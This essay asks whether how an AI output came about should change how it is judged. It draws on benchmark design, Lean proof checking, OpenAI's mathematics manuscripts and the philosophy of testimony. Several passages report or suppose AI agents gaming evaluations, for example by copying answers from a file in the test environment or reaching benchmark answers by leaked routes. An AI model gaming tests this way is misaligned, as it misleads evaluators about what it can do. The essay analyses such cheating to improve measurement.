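# Whether the provenance of an AI model's output should affect how it is evaluated

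## What provenance is and what an evaluation can be about

Evaluators of an AI model usually start from something the model has produced, such as an answer, an essay or a piece of code. They can judge this output by itself or also consider its provenance, meaning everything about how it came to be. The choice matters most when two outputs match word for word and differ only in provenance. People who design and interpret tests of AI disagree about whether such outputs should receive different verdicts.

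Suppose two AI systems take a test that includes the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5?" The first system counts 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, subtracts the 66 multiples of 15 it counted twice, and submits "467". The second lists the files on the computer where the test runs, finds one that contains the answers, copies the right line, and submits "467". A grading program that compares submissions with the answer key gives each system one point.

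An agent, which is an AI system that uses tools and acts over many steps, can solve a task from the information that the test designers meant to provide, or it can pick up the answer during the test. Luo and Peng (2026) note in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* that ordinary accuracy scores are the same in both cases. They call the information missing from these scores "success provenance", and they distinguish it from whether the agent succeeded at the task and whether the result it claims really occurred.

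### Output, provenance and evaluation

The output is whatever the system hands over for judgement. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the output from the transcript and the outcome. The transcript is the complete record of one attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results. The outcome is the state of the real or simulated world when the attempt ends. An agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

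Where the output stops and its history begins is partly up to the evaluator. Had the counting question asked for the working as well as the number, the working would be part of the output, and the two submissions would probably not match. (They still could. A system that has copied 467 can write out a plausible calculation afterwards.)

The notion of provenance is older than language models. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard for recording the history of data, defines it as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities that produce, influence or deliver an item. Such a record helps a reader decide whether to trust the item and whom to credit for it. For the output of an AI model, the record has these parts:

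- the model, including its version and the training behind it;
- the prompt, including earlier turns of the conversation and any instructions that the user does not see;
- the harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test;
- the attempts, meaning how many the system made and how someone chose the one that counted;
- the human help, from a hint halfway through to a final edit;
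- the process, meaning the steps between prompt and output, such as a calculation, a web search or a look at a file.

In the counting case, everything except the process could be the same. The same model, given the same prompt in the same harness, might calculate the answer in one run and copy it in another.

The process is also the hardest part to establish, because something can be present during the work without contributing to it. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it, so the finished painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a system might open the answer file after reaching 467 and leave its answer unchanged. It would be a mistake to conclude that the system copied the answer, even from an accurate log entry for the opened file.

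In the broad sense, an evaluation is any procedure that ends in a verdict. Anthropic's guide uses a narrower sense, in which an evaluator gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to its output to measure success. Even in this sense, the evaluator grades an output but often wants to learn about the system that produced it.

### The output, the system and the author

An evaluation can be about whether an output is true, correct or harmful. It can also be about what the system can do or tends to do, or about whether the speaker or author was honest and deserves credit or blame.

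A verdict on a system is about more than any single text. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a latent property, which is not directly observed but explains and predicts success across many tasks. A propensity is a system's tendency to behave in a certain way, and evaluators who study it estimate how likely that behavior is, whether or not the system could behave otherwise. The answer "467" is at most one piece of evidence about a system's capability or propensity.

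Four versions of the counting case show how the verdicts come apart. In all four the submission is the same three digits.

| How "467" came about | The output | The system's skill at counting | The author's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated, with the file unopened | Correct | Some evidence of skill | Nothing to object to |
| Copied, against the rules | Correct | Little or no evidence | A breach |
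| Copied, with no rule or clear expectation against it | Correct | Little or no evidence | Nothing to object to |
| Calculated, then checked against the file in breach of the rules | Correct | Some evidence of skill | A breach |

The word "cheating" blurs the distinction between the last two columns. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines cheating by the damage to the measurement: a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice. The post's background page, NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, explicitly bases this judgment on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. It sets aside whether the model understood, or should have understood, that its solution broke an unstated expectation, and treats a model's willingness to violate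 the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue. By this definition, the permitted copying in the third row can be cheating if the evaluator wanted to measure counting.

*CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether agents try to cheat, is closer to the column on conduct. Each of its environments combines an expectation of honest work, a planted clue to a shortcut and a defined cheating action. An agent that comes across the clue counts as cheating only if it then takes that action, for instance by deliberately reading the reference answers.

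A correction to a published score shows how easily a word for judging answers can be used to judge the system that produced them. Anthropic had tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web but easy to verify. An improved detection method later found 11 answers that the model had reached by unintended routes in a set-up with several cooperating agents. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the model's best single-agent set-up, Anthropic marked three such answers as incorrect without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Those answers had previously counted as correct, and the correction presumably did not change whether they were true. "Incorrect" here meant that they should not add to the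 system's score. The rerun results also show that it is risky to infer that a system that found an answer improperly could not have found it otherwise.

To judge the author, an evaluator has to decide who the author is. Candidates include the model, the company that trained it, the user who wrote the prompt and the person who publishes the result under their own name. W3C allows for several responsible parties at once. If a student puts up a web page on the instructions of a university department, both bear some responsibility, but the department's role may matter a good deal and the student's identity hardly at all. People disagree about whether a language model can be honest or dishonest, but an evaluator doesn't have to settle that question to record that a model opened a forbidden file.

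### Screening off

Provenance can be irrelevant to one of these verdicts and decisive for another. Probability theory has a precise term for irrelevance of this kind. An output screens off its origin from a property when, for someone who already knows the output, learning the origin changes nothing about how likely the property is. Writing Q for the statement that the property holds, the condition is

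P(Q | output, origin) = P(Q | output)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability of Q for someone who knows both the output and its origin, and the right side is the probability for someone who knows only the output. The equality has to hold for every origin the output might have had.

Similarly, a guest who has tasted the cake at a dinner party knows whether it is too sweet, and learning that it came from a bakery does not change that. But learning this does take away the guest's reason for thinking that the host bakes well.

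In the counting case, an evaluator with the answer key knows that 467 is right regardless of how a system arrived at it. But the calculated answer is much stronger evidence than the copied one that the system can solve similar problems.

Whether the output screens off its provenance also depends on what else the evaluator knows. Suppose she has no answer key and cannot do the sum herself. Learning that the system copied its answer from the official key should make her more confident that 467 is right, but less inclined to credit the system with skill at counting.

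The truth of some outputs depends on what happened when the model produced them, so even a well-informed reader cannot judge it from the words alone. "I worked this out myself" is true only if the model did the calculation rather than copying the answer. "Your flight has been booked" may be true after one booking attempt and false after another.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on sharing text that a language model has written, argues that how a reader should interpret a text, and deal with the person who published it, depends on the process behind it. The essay rejects the claim that text screens off thought, which implies that if two people think along different lines but publish identical texts, the difference in their thinking can't matter to readers, who see only the text. Among other things, readers want to know what the writer believes and whether the writer will stand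 by the claim, and the wording may not settle either.

### Benchmarks, red-team tests and judge models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of reported problems from popular Python projects. The system under test writes a fix, and a program then runs the project's tests. The fix passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no others break. The program needs the code but no information about where it came from. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of governments that work on AI testing, notes that some people use "benchmark" for a single set of tasks and "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. The guidance calls the set of tasks an evaluation.

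The same guidance recommends using the same criteria and graders for every model in a comparison, but it is more flexible about the prompts and settings used to generate the outputs. An evaluator measuring a model's capabilities may need to adapt the prompt to that model, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do. Grading outputs with different provenance in the same way is therefore ordinary practice, and sometimes recommended.

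Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, add a component that many benchmarks lack. They write a test protocol as

𝒫 = {E, I, S, V}

where E is the environment in which the agent works, I the flow of information to it, S the scoring function and V the verification mechanism. The scoring function assigns credit. The verification mechanism supplies evidence that the agent earned the credit in a way that fits the claim about its capability. One task that they audited called for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The agent submitted a publicly documented optimal network of 60 comparisons, and the grader awarded the full score of 1.0. The record of the run contained no search by the agent for a design of its own. S had worked as intended, since the network was a valid solution, and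 only V could have caught the problem.

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it behave badly. A tester might ask for dangerous instructions and, if the system refuses, rephrase the request or put it in a story until the system complies or the tester gives up. The evidence is usually the system's replies, but the purpose is to find weaknesses in its safeguards.

The harness complicates any statement about "the model". According to Anthropic, someone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the harness working together, so the score belongs to the combination. (Anthropic also speaks of an "evaluation harness", the separate infrastructure that runs the tests and collects the grades.)

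A judge model is a language model that grades outputs, either its own or another model's. Evaluators use one when a task, such as writing a research summary or talking with a customer, has too many acceptable answers to check against a key. Anthropic's guide lists flexibility as one strength of these graders. It also lists weaknesses, including that they can give the same input different grades and that they need calibration against human graders. NAAIMES likewise advises checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The evaluator decides whether to show a judge model only the reply, the whole transcript, or even the name of the system that wrote the reply.

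### Three views of provenance

The output-only view is that identical outputs deserve identical verdicts, whatever produced them. The contextualist view is that identical texts can differ in meaning, worth or evidential weight because of their origin. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* takes this view of texts that people publish. The third view treats an output as evidence about the system that produced it, so provenance matters to the extent that it changes what an evaluator may infer. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) takes a similar approach to benchmarks, treating evaluation as a problem of inference.

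## The view that only the output should count

A grading program applies the output-only view if it gives a model one point for answering "467" whether the model calculated or copied the number. Its designers may just have wanted something simple, but there is also a principled case for treating identical outputs alike, starting with the people who use them.

### Identical texts, identical effects

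If a leaflet tells a patient to take ten times the right dose of a drug, how much harm it does depends on the words, the patient and what she already knows about the drug, not on whether a careless pharmacist or a language model wrote it. When the reader and the situation are fixed, only the text can vary, so identical texts must have the same effects.

The benefits of an output also do not depend on where it came from. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its unreleased models. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched some of them for methods and lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones) that other people might reuse, leaving their validity and novelty for later study. Xie then applied one lemma to a further problem, about how large certain computing circuits have to be. If the lemma is true, it supports that argument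 just as well as it would if a graduate student had thought of it.

One possible objection is that people react differently to a text when they learn that a machine wrote it. But a reader who sees the label "written by AI" has more information than one who doesn't, so the two are not in the same situation. This response preserves the argument but limits it to readers who know the same amount about the text's origin.

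The argument also assumes that an output should be judged by its effects on the reader. This assumption is plausible for judging harm, and safety training that grades a model's replies rather than the requests behind them relies on similar reasoning. The assumption is much less plausible for judging whether the writer was honest.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of its origin when that origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. A common example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was a poor reason to accept the structure and no reason to reject it, but chemists could judge the structure by how well it explained how benzene behaved. "A chatbot wrote this proof, so it must be wrong" is a bad argument for the same reason,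 at least from a critic who could read the proof.

Some appeals to a source are sound. If the only reason to believe that it is 30 degrees is a thermometer reading, learning that the thermometer is broken removes that reason, though it doesn't show that the temperature is something else. Someone who can't check what an expert says has to go by how the expert knows it and how often she has been right before. The source also matters when a claim is about its own origin.

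Whether provenance matters depends on whether the person judging a claim has assessed the grounds for it herself. A critic who has followed every line of a proof learns nothing more about the truth of the theorem from the author's name, but one who has read only the abstract can reasonably give some weight to the author's record. The genetic fallacy is therefore a good reason not to dismiss a text unread, but not a reason to believe a text that no one has checked.

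### Blind assessment

Many universities mark exam scripts under candidate numbers, some journals hide authors' names from reviewers, and many orchestras hold auditions behind a screen. The organisers worry that an assessor will be more generous to a performance if she knows that someone famous gave it. She usually can't tell how far the name has swayed her, so she can't correct for it, and the safest remedy is to hide the name. (Experiments that attach different source labels to the same text try to measure how large the effect is.)

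The attention OpenAI's manuscripts received suggests that a well-known name can get work read. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

Readers can also trust a result because of the eminent people whom the company invited to look at it. A panel of mathematicians that advises on the release of such results recommended that AI companies not pick individual experts for early access. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists "borrowed reputation", which presumably means this kind of trust, among the panel's reasons.

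Still, the use of blind assessment does not show that only the output should count. An exam board can hide names because markers misuse them, yet accept that the names carry information. It will want to know who wrote a script if it suspects cheating. Blind assessment can also lead to mistakes. If Bauerschmidt had received the manuscripts with no hint of their origin, he might have dismissed a true theorem.

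### How Lean checks a proof

An assessor who can check everything that matters does not need the author's record and has no reason to be swayed by it. Formal proof comes closest to this ideal. People and AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, a programming language. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks every step mechanically.

Suppose the theorem is that if P implies Q, and Q implies R, then P implies R. In Lean, a proof that P implies Q works like a function. Its input is a proof of P and its result is a proof of Q. Let f be this function, let g be the function that turns a proof of Q into a proof of R, and let p be any proof of P. The core of the formal proof is then

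g(f(p))

The function f takes a proof of P, and p is one, so f(p) is a proof of Q. The function g takes a proof of Q, and f(p) is one, so the whole expression is a proof of R, as the theorem requires. If the author had written g(p) instead, the kernel would have rejected the file, because p is a proof of P and not of Q. Proofs of difficult theorems contain vast numbers of such steps, but the kernel applies the same fixed rules to all of them.

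An evaluator can check a Lean proof without knowing how its author found it. Lean's kernel will accept a proof if every step follows the rules, even if an AI system guessed it after a thousand failures. The evaluator must still reject files in which the author has left a gap by writing "sorry" or has added axioms.

A checker of this kind can also handle proofs too long for any referee to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), he released it as a Lean formalisation, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note.

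### What the check leaves open

The kernel checks the formal theorem exactly as written, which may differ from what people think it means. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction can pass the check and still mean something its author never intended.

Experts make mistakes of this sort too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) presents Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal. The team spent ten months formalising the statements alone, and reviewed each one in depth. AI audits then found no significant issue for 32 of the papers, but found mistakes in the team's formal statements for 11. For the other 7, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem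 was false. One paper, for instance, gave an upper bound on a positive quantity using the logarithm of another number. That bound fails when the number is 1, because its logarithm is then 0.

When the team couldn't tell what a published statement meant, they asked its authors. This is a difficulty for the output-only view, because the text alone had not settled the meaning. The meaning of a well-known conjecture is usually clear from the existing literature, but when an obscure theorem comes from a model, there may be nobody to ask. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the release, and suspected that the model had generated them itself.

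A Lean file may also come with a proof in ordinary language, and the kernel never sees that one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate the problem with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of this, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. That factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) is 1. ChatGPT found the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who heard only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

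In September 2026 OpenAI released a paper about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, together with a Lean formalisation. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they diverge. At one point the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the matching theorem in Lean needs five and so proves something weaker. They conclude that the Lean file does not guarantee that the paper is right, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. An evaluator who judges only outputs can accept all this if she treats the paper and the Lean file as separate outputs.

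A valid proof may also be old. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Liu mentions a later case in which an Erdős problem solved with AI turned out to be a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

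Lean would accept a correct proof whether or not the result is new. To learn whether it is new, someone has to search the literature, which means looking beyond the output but not at its provenance. A theorem published in 2012 is not new in 2026, even if the model rediscovered it without help.

### What mathematicians found in the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI announced its manuscripts on October 6 under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They cover 372 groups of related results, and the company selected them after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI released summaries of some of the model's reasoning but did not publish the model's name or the prompts, so mathematicians had to judge the manuscripts mainly by their content.

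Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of part of the collection, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, whereas Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI. The company also revised fourteen other manuscripts, some to repair a proof and others to clarify its assumptions.

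More errors probably remain. Liu's research group built a tool in which one AI agent looks for mistakes in a written proof and another tests whether they are real. It reported mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI manuscripts that Liu lists. These results come from the tool's own developers, and a theorem can be true even if its proof contains a mistake. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

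How well a manuscript reads is a poor guide to whether it is right. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, warns that models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still have a fundamental problem that takes an expert a long time to find. A correct paper can also be hard to read. One manuscript, which comes with a Lean proof, claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years, but her husband reports in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) that she could not read the paper without help from an AI model. He adds that almost nobody seemed to have understood any of the new proofs yet.

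One can measure even the clumsiness of a formal proof without knowing who wrote it. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library with mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof larger than it would have been without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. The kernel still accepts such proofs, but a reader may reasonably prefer more elegant ones.

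The same model produced the formalised and the unformalised results, so knowing which model it was doesn't tell a mathematician which theorems she can rely on. The Lean proofs help her much more, but until someone checks the results that lack them, she has to use other evidence. Sutherland's forecast covers hundreds of proofs that he can hardly have checked one by one, and the model's record on the others is an obvious piece of evidence to consult.

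### When tests cover only part of an output

Most outputs are closer to the unformalised manuscripts than to the formalised ones. Software is a good example because programmers test it all the time. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it shows how the program behaves on those inputs but not on others. Even a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, checking them all would take more than 580 years.

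Simple arithmetic shows how the importance of origin shrinks as the tests improve. Suppose that a share r of the programs from some system are correct, that every correct program passes the tests, and that a share e of the faulty ones slip through as well. The probability that a program is correct, given that it passed, is

r / (r + (1 − r)e)

The table applies this formula to two imaginary systems, one of which writes correct programs 90% of the time and the other 50%.

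| Faulty programs that pass the tests | Program from the 90% system | Program from the 50% system |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 99% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The system's record matters less as the tests improve, from being the evaluator's only evidence when the tests are useless to adding nothing when they are perfect. The calculation assumes that faulty programs from both systems are equally likely to pass. If one system tailors its programs to the tests, more of its faulty programs will pass, which gives the evaluator another reason to ask which system wrote the program.

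If the two programs match character for character, they behave identically on the same machine, so either both are correct or neither is. An evaluator who knows that they match can't rationally be 99% sure that one is correct and 91% sure that the other is. Identical outputs therefore deserve the same verdict on correctness, even if she has to use what she knows about both systems to reach it.

Sensible defenders of the output-only view accept two limits. First, the view covers judgements of the output, such as whether a proof is valid or a program is safe to run, and leaves open what the system can do and who deserves credit. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents an earlier set of results with Lean proofs, draws the same distinction when it argues that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system would be a misrepresentation.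 Second, the view is weaker the less of an output anyone can check. A reader can test a recipe in an evening but may never find out whether investment advice was any good.

### Text that is worth reading

Much of the text in online discussions takes effort to check. In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the essayist Gwern Branwen proposes that people on the forum LessWrong and in similar communities improve any text that an AI model has written or edited before they post it. They should check that the references exist and support what the text says, fix any problems, and make sure that the model's edits are improvements.

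Branwen's standard is mostly about quality. He explicitly opposes banning AI, which he hopes will make people better writers. He objects to average text that nobody has filtered or corrected. Readers could get the same text by pasting the original comment into a chatbot themselves, so a poster who does it for them has added nothing.

Origin still matters under the policy. The rule exempts text that someone openly posts as a sample of what a model would write, so a paragraph that is acceptable with that label can be unacceptable without it. The duty to improve a text also applies only if an AI model helped write it. And Branwen thinks a comment should never take its author much less effort to write than it takes readers to read.

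Suppose two people get the same excellent comment from a chatbot. One spends an hour checking every reference, finds nothing to correct and posts it. The other posts it after a glance. A judge who looks only at the words has to treat the comments alike, and they are equally accurate. But Branwen's objection to unchecked text applies only to the second person, who left the checking to readers.

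## The view that identical words can be different acts

If two people post the same chatbot-written comment, one after checking it for an hour and the other after glancing at it, they do different things with the same words. Philosophers of art were arguing about identical works with different histories long before chatbots existed, and one of their favourite examples comes from Jorge Luis Borges's short story "Pierre Menard, Author of the Quixote".

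### One book or two

In "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*" (1939), Jorge Luis Borges imagines an early twentieth-century French writer who sets out to compose pages of Cervantes's *Don Quixote*. Menard wants to arrive at the same words by himself, without copying them, and he manages two chapters and part of a third. The narrator compares a line by Cervantes, which describes history as the mother of truth, with the identical line by Menard. He reads Cervantes's line as ordinary rhetorical praise of history, but he reads Menard's, written by a contemporary of the philosopher William James, as the startling idea that history creates truth instead of recording it.

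Read as an argument, the comparison goes like this:

1. The line is conventional as Cervantes wrote it and original as Menard wrote it.
2. One and the same piece of writing can't be both conventional and original.
3. So Cervantes and Menard produced different pieces of writing, although the words are identical.

Borges may not have expected readers to accept this. The narrator is a devoted friend of Menard's, and bias in favour of an author could produce the same praise.

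The philosopher Arthur Danto took the idea seriously. In *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981), he imagines an exhibition of red canvases that nobody could tell apart by looking. One shows the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed and the Egyptians have drowned. Others are a Moscow landscape with the title "Red Square" and a still life of a red tablecloth. There is also a canvas that someone has merely covered in red paint, which isn't an artwork at all. His argument is roughly this:

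1. Objects that look exactly alike can be about different things, and some of them may be about nothing.
2. What a work is about helps to determine which work it is.
3. So objects that look exactly alike can be different works, and one can be a work while another is not.

What a painting is about depends on facts that no viewer can see in it, such as who painted it, when, and with what idea in mind. Danto thinks the same is true of Menard's pages.

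Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin reject this conclusion for literature in their article "Interpretation and Identity" (1986):

1. A literary work is a text, and which text it is depends only on the language and the sequence of characters.
2. Menard's pages and the matching pages by Cervantes have the same characters in the same language.
3. So they are the same work.

On this account, Menard wrote out part of *Don Quixote* again and perhaps suggested a new way to read it. Anyone with an ordinary copy of the book can read it that way too, and a text can have many good interpretations while still being one work. It would be the same work even if a monkey had typed it by chance. The language does matter, since "chat" means a conversation in English and a cat in French.

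Goodman had argued earlier that paintings differ from texts, because a perfect copy of a Rembrandt is still a forgery, whereas every accurate copy of a poem is the poem. One can therefore accept Danto's argument about the canvases and side with Goodman and Elgin about books. But Goodman and Elgin's argument depends almost entirely on its first premise, which a follower of Danto will deny.

Suppose a language model and a poet whose father has just died write the same four lines about a father's death. For Goodman and Elgin, there is one poem, so a judge who ranks the poet's version higher as a poem is making a mistake. For Danto, there may be two poems, because only the poet's is about a particular man. Both sides can agree on how each version was written, so much of the dispute is over which facts about a poem's origin are part of the poem.

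Goodman and Elgin could also agree that people can use identical texts to do different things. "I do" is the same text at a wedding and at the rehearsal the day before, but nobody gets married at the rehearsal. The philosopher J. L. Austin based a theory on such cases. It concerns speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as promising, warning or asserting. Goodman and Elgin could grant that a person makes an assertion with a sentence and a monkey typing the same sentence doesn't, and still insist that both produced one text.

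### What readers want from an assertion

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* is about what a person does by publishing a statement. Readers can't check most of what other people tell them, so they rely on each person's record. They judge that record separately for each subject, so they may trust one friend about mathematics and another about dealing with emotions. A writer who asserts something therefore stakes some reputation on it. This stops working if people can disown their mistakes by explaining that they had only pasted in chatbot text.

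Readers may also want to ask the writer for an example or a definition, or find out which alternatives she considered and where she is least sure. Benson-Tilsen values even a literally false text if its writer was struggling to express something true, because readers may be able to work out what the writer meant.

Questions also help readers trace a claim to its source. In one of the essay's examples, David hears from Carol that Alice is a liar and from Bob that she is a cheat. Both are repeating what Eve told them, and if David doesn't know this, he counts Eve's testimony twice. Ten posts that rely on the same language model could mislead readers in the same way, even if ten different people signed them.

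The stronger of Benson-Tilsen's two claims about text from a model is that it is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". He argues that no mind is carrying out an investigation, noticing contradictions or changing its views from one text to the next. In the discussion below the essay, he says models may well have the mental states needed to use grammar or to know that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but he thinks they lack the deeper thinking that creates new concepts.

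One commenter objected that GPT-5 had written code and corrected its own work while solving a scientific task. Benson-Tilsen didn't accept this as the kind of investigation he meant. He dated his claim to 2025, and the mathematical results OpenAI has released since then make it harder to argue that models never investigate anything.

The weaker claim is that the text isn't the poster's testimony, whatever the nature of the model. Readers take a post under someone's name to express what that person thinks and will answer for. If the poster didn't form those thoughts, readers learn little about her and may come to believe something false. This would hold even if the model had a rich mental life. As another commenter noted, nearly the same objection applies to human ghostwriters, though they were too expensive to cause much trouble on internet forums.

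Benson-Tilsen doubts that a poster can make the text her own by checking it. If it contains surprising claims that she hasn't investigated, he argues, she doesn't know enough to post it. If she has investigated them, he thinks she could write something better herself. And if nothing in it is surprising, he sees no reason to post it. The argument is weakest when the poster has investigated the claims, because someone can know a subject thoroughly and still write badly, especially in a second language.

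He also concedes that thinking about a text can improve it, but only if the author would change the text on finding a fault. This helps with the case of the two people who post the same comment. The careful poster would have removed a false reference, while the careless one would have left it in. A reader who can't check the references therefore has good reason to trust the careful poster's comment more, even though the words are the same.

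### Texts that need nobody behind them

Another commenter compared two posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture and is easy to verify. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.) The other contains first-person accounts of human rights abuses, which the author gathered by interviewing Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If it turns out that a model produced both posts, the number is as valuable as before but the interviews are worthless, whether or not readers could have guessed that a model produced them.

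This is a good reply to the sweeping version of Benson-Tilsen's view. Nobody has to vouch for a disproof that anyone can check, but someone does have to vouch for the interviews, because their value depends on whether the veterans exist and said these things.

Many texts that people read purely for information lie between these cases. A programmer who opens a manual wants to know what a command does and probably doesn't care what the author was thinking. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) divides his writing along these lines. He lets a model update the documentation of his code, but writes anything with opinions or the word "I" himself. He also deletes any sentence in the documentation that gives a reason for a design, such as making the code easier to maintain, because the model made the reason up.

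A reader who can't test the command still has to judge it by how reliable its source is, but that source doesn't have to be a person whose reputation is at stake. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) describes what people learn from chatbots as "quasi-testimony" and connects it to what scientists learn from instruments, which assert nothing.

DuVall (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that a model can count as a credible expert under the right conditions, but not as a credible ordinary testifier, and that a belief resting merely on its word is not justified. Philosophers disagree about when a person's word is enough to justify a belief. If a new neighbour says that the main road is closed, reductionists hold that the listener needs positive reasons to think the neighbour reliable, while anti-reductionists do not require them. DuVall argues that language models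 fail as ordinary testifiers on both accounts, and on a third that combines them.

### LessWrong's policy on AI text

LessWrong cites Benson-Tilsen's essay in the 2026 post that sets out its current policy on AI text. The moderators justify the policy on the ground that the poster didn't produce the words, so it doesn't rely on the claim that models lack minds. They compare posting AI text to plagiarism, which takes credit from the real author but also misinforms readers about what the supposed author believes. For example, when readers ask a poster why she is so confident of a claim, she may reread it and find that she isn't confident of it.

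An author must put "LLM output" in a labelled block that names the model. Whether a text counts as LLM output depends on how it came about:

| How the text came about | LLM output? |
|---|---|
| A model wrote all of it | Yes |
| A model wrote it and a person revised it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model revised it substantially | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model revised it lightly | No |
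| A person wrote it, using facts or arguments found with a model's help | No |
| It is computer code | No |

Identical texts can get different labels under the rules. If a person heavily revises a model's draft until it matches, word for word, an essay that someone else wrote alone, only the revised draft has to go in a block. The exemption for code fits the reply about checkable content, since a reader can run a program without asking what its author believed. The policy doesn't give this as the reason, though.

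LessWrong enforces its provenance rule with an automated detector and rejects posts whose text outside the labelled blocks scores above a threshold. The detector estimates provenance from the words alone, so it would accept or reject the revised draft and the solitary essay together, because their words are identical even though their origins differ.

Many authors also find it hard to say which words are theirs. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, dictates a full draft, has a model turn the recording into prose in his style, then edits the result. He worried that the policy would force him to label several of his most widely read posts as the work of a model. The moderators answered that cleaning up dictation was acceptable and that the detector had not flagged his posts. Another commenter said that good writing by a person and a model together can almost never be divided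 into human and AI blocks. The moderators accept that the feature doesn't suit such cases well.

Nanda suggested that authors could instead declare that they stand by a text as much as if they had written it. This is close to what Benson-Tilsen wants from a testifier. A moderator replied that Nanda's suggestion was roughly his own standard, but that he did not trust people to apply it correctly, and that even experienced users made mistakes. LessWrong had relied more on the author's word under its older policy, which required authors to vouch for everything in the text and spend at least a minute on every 50 words.

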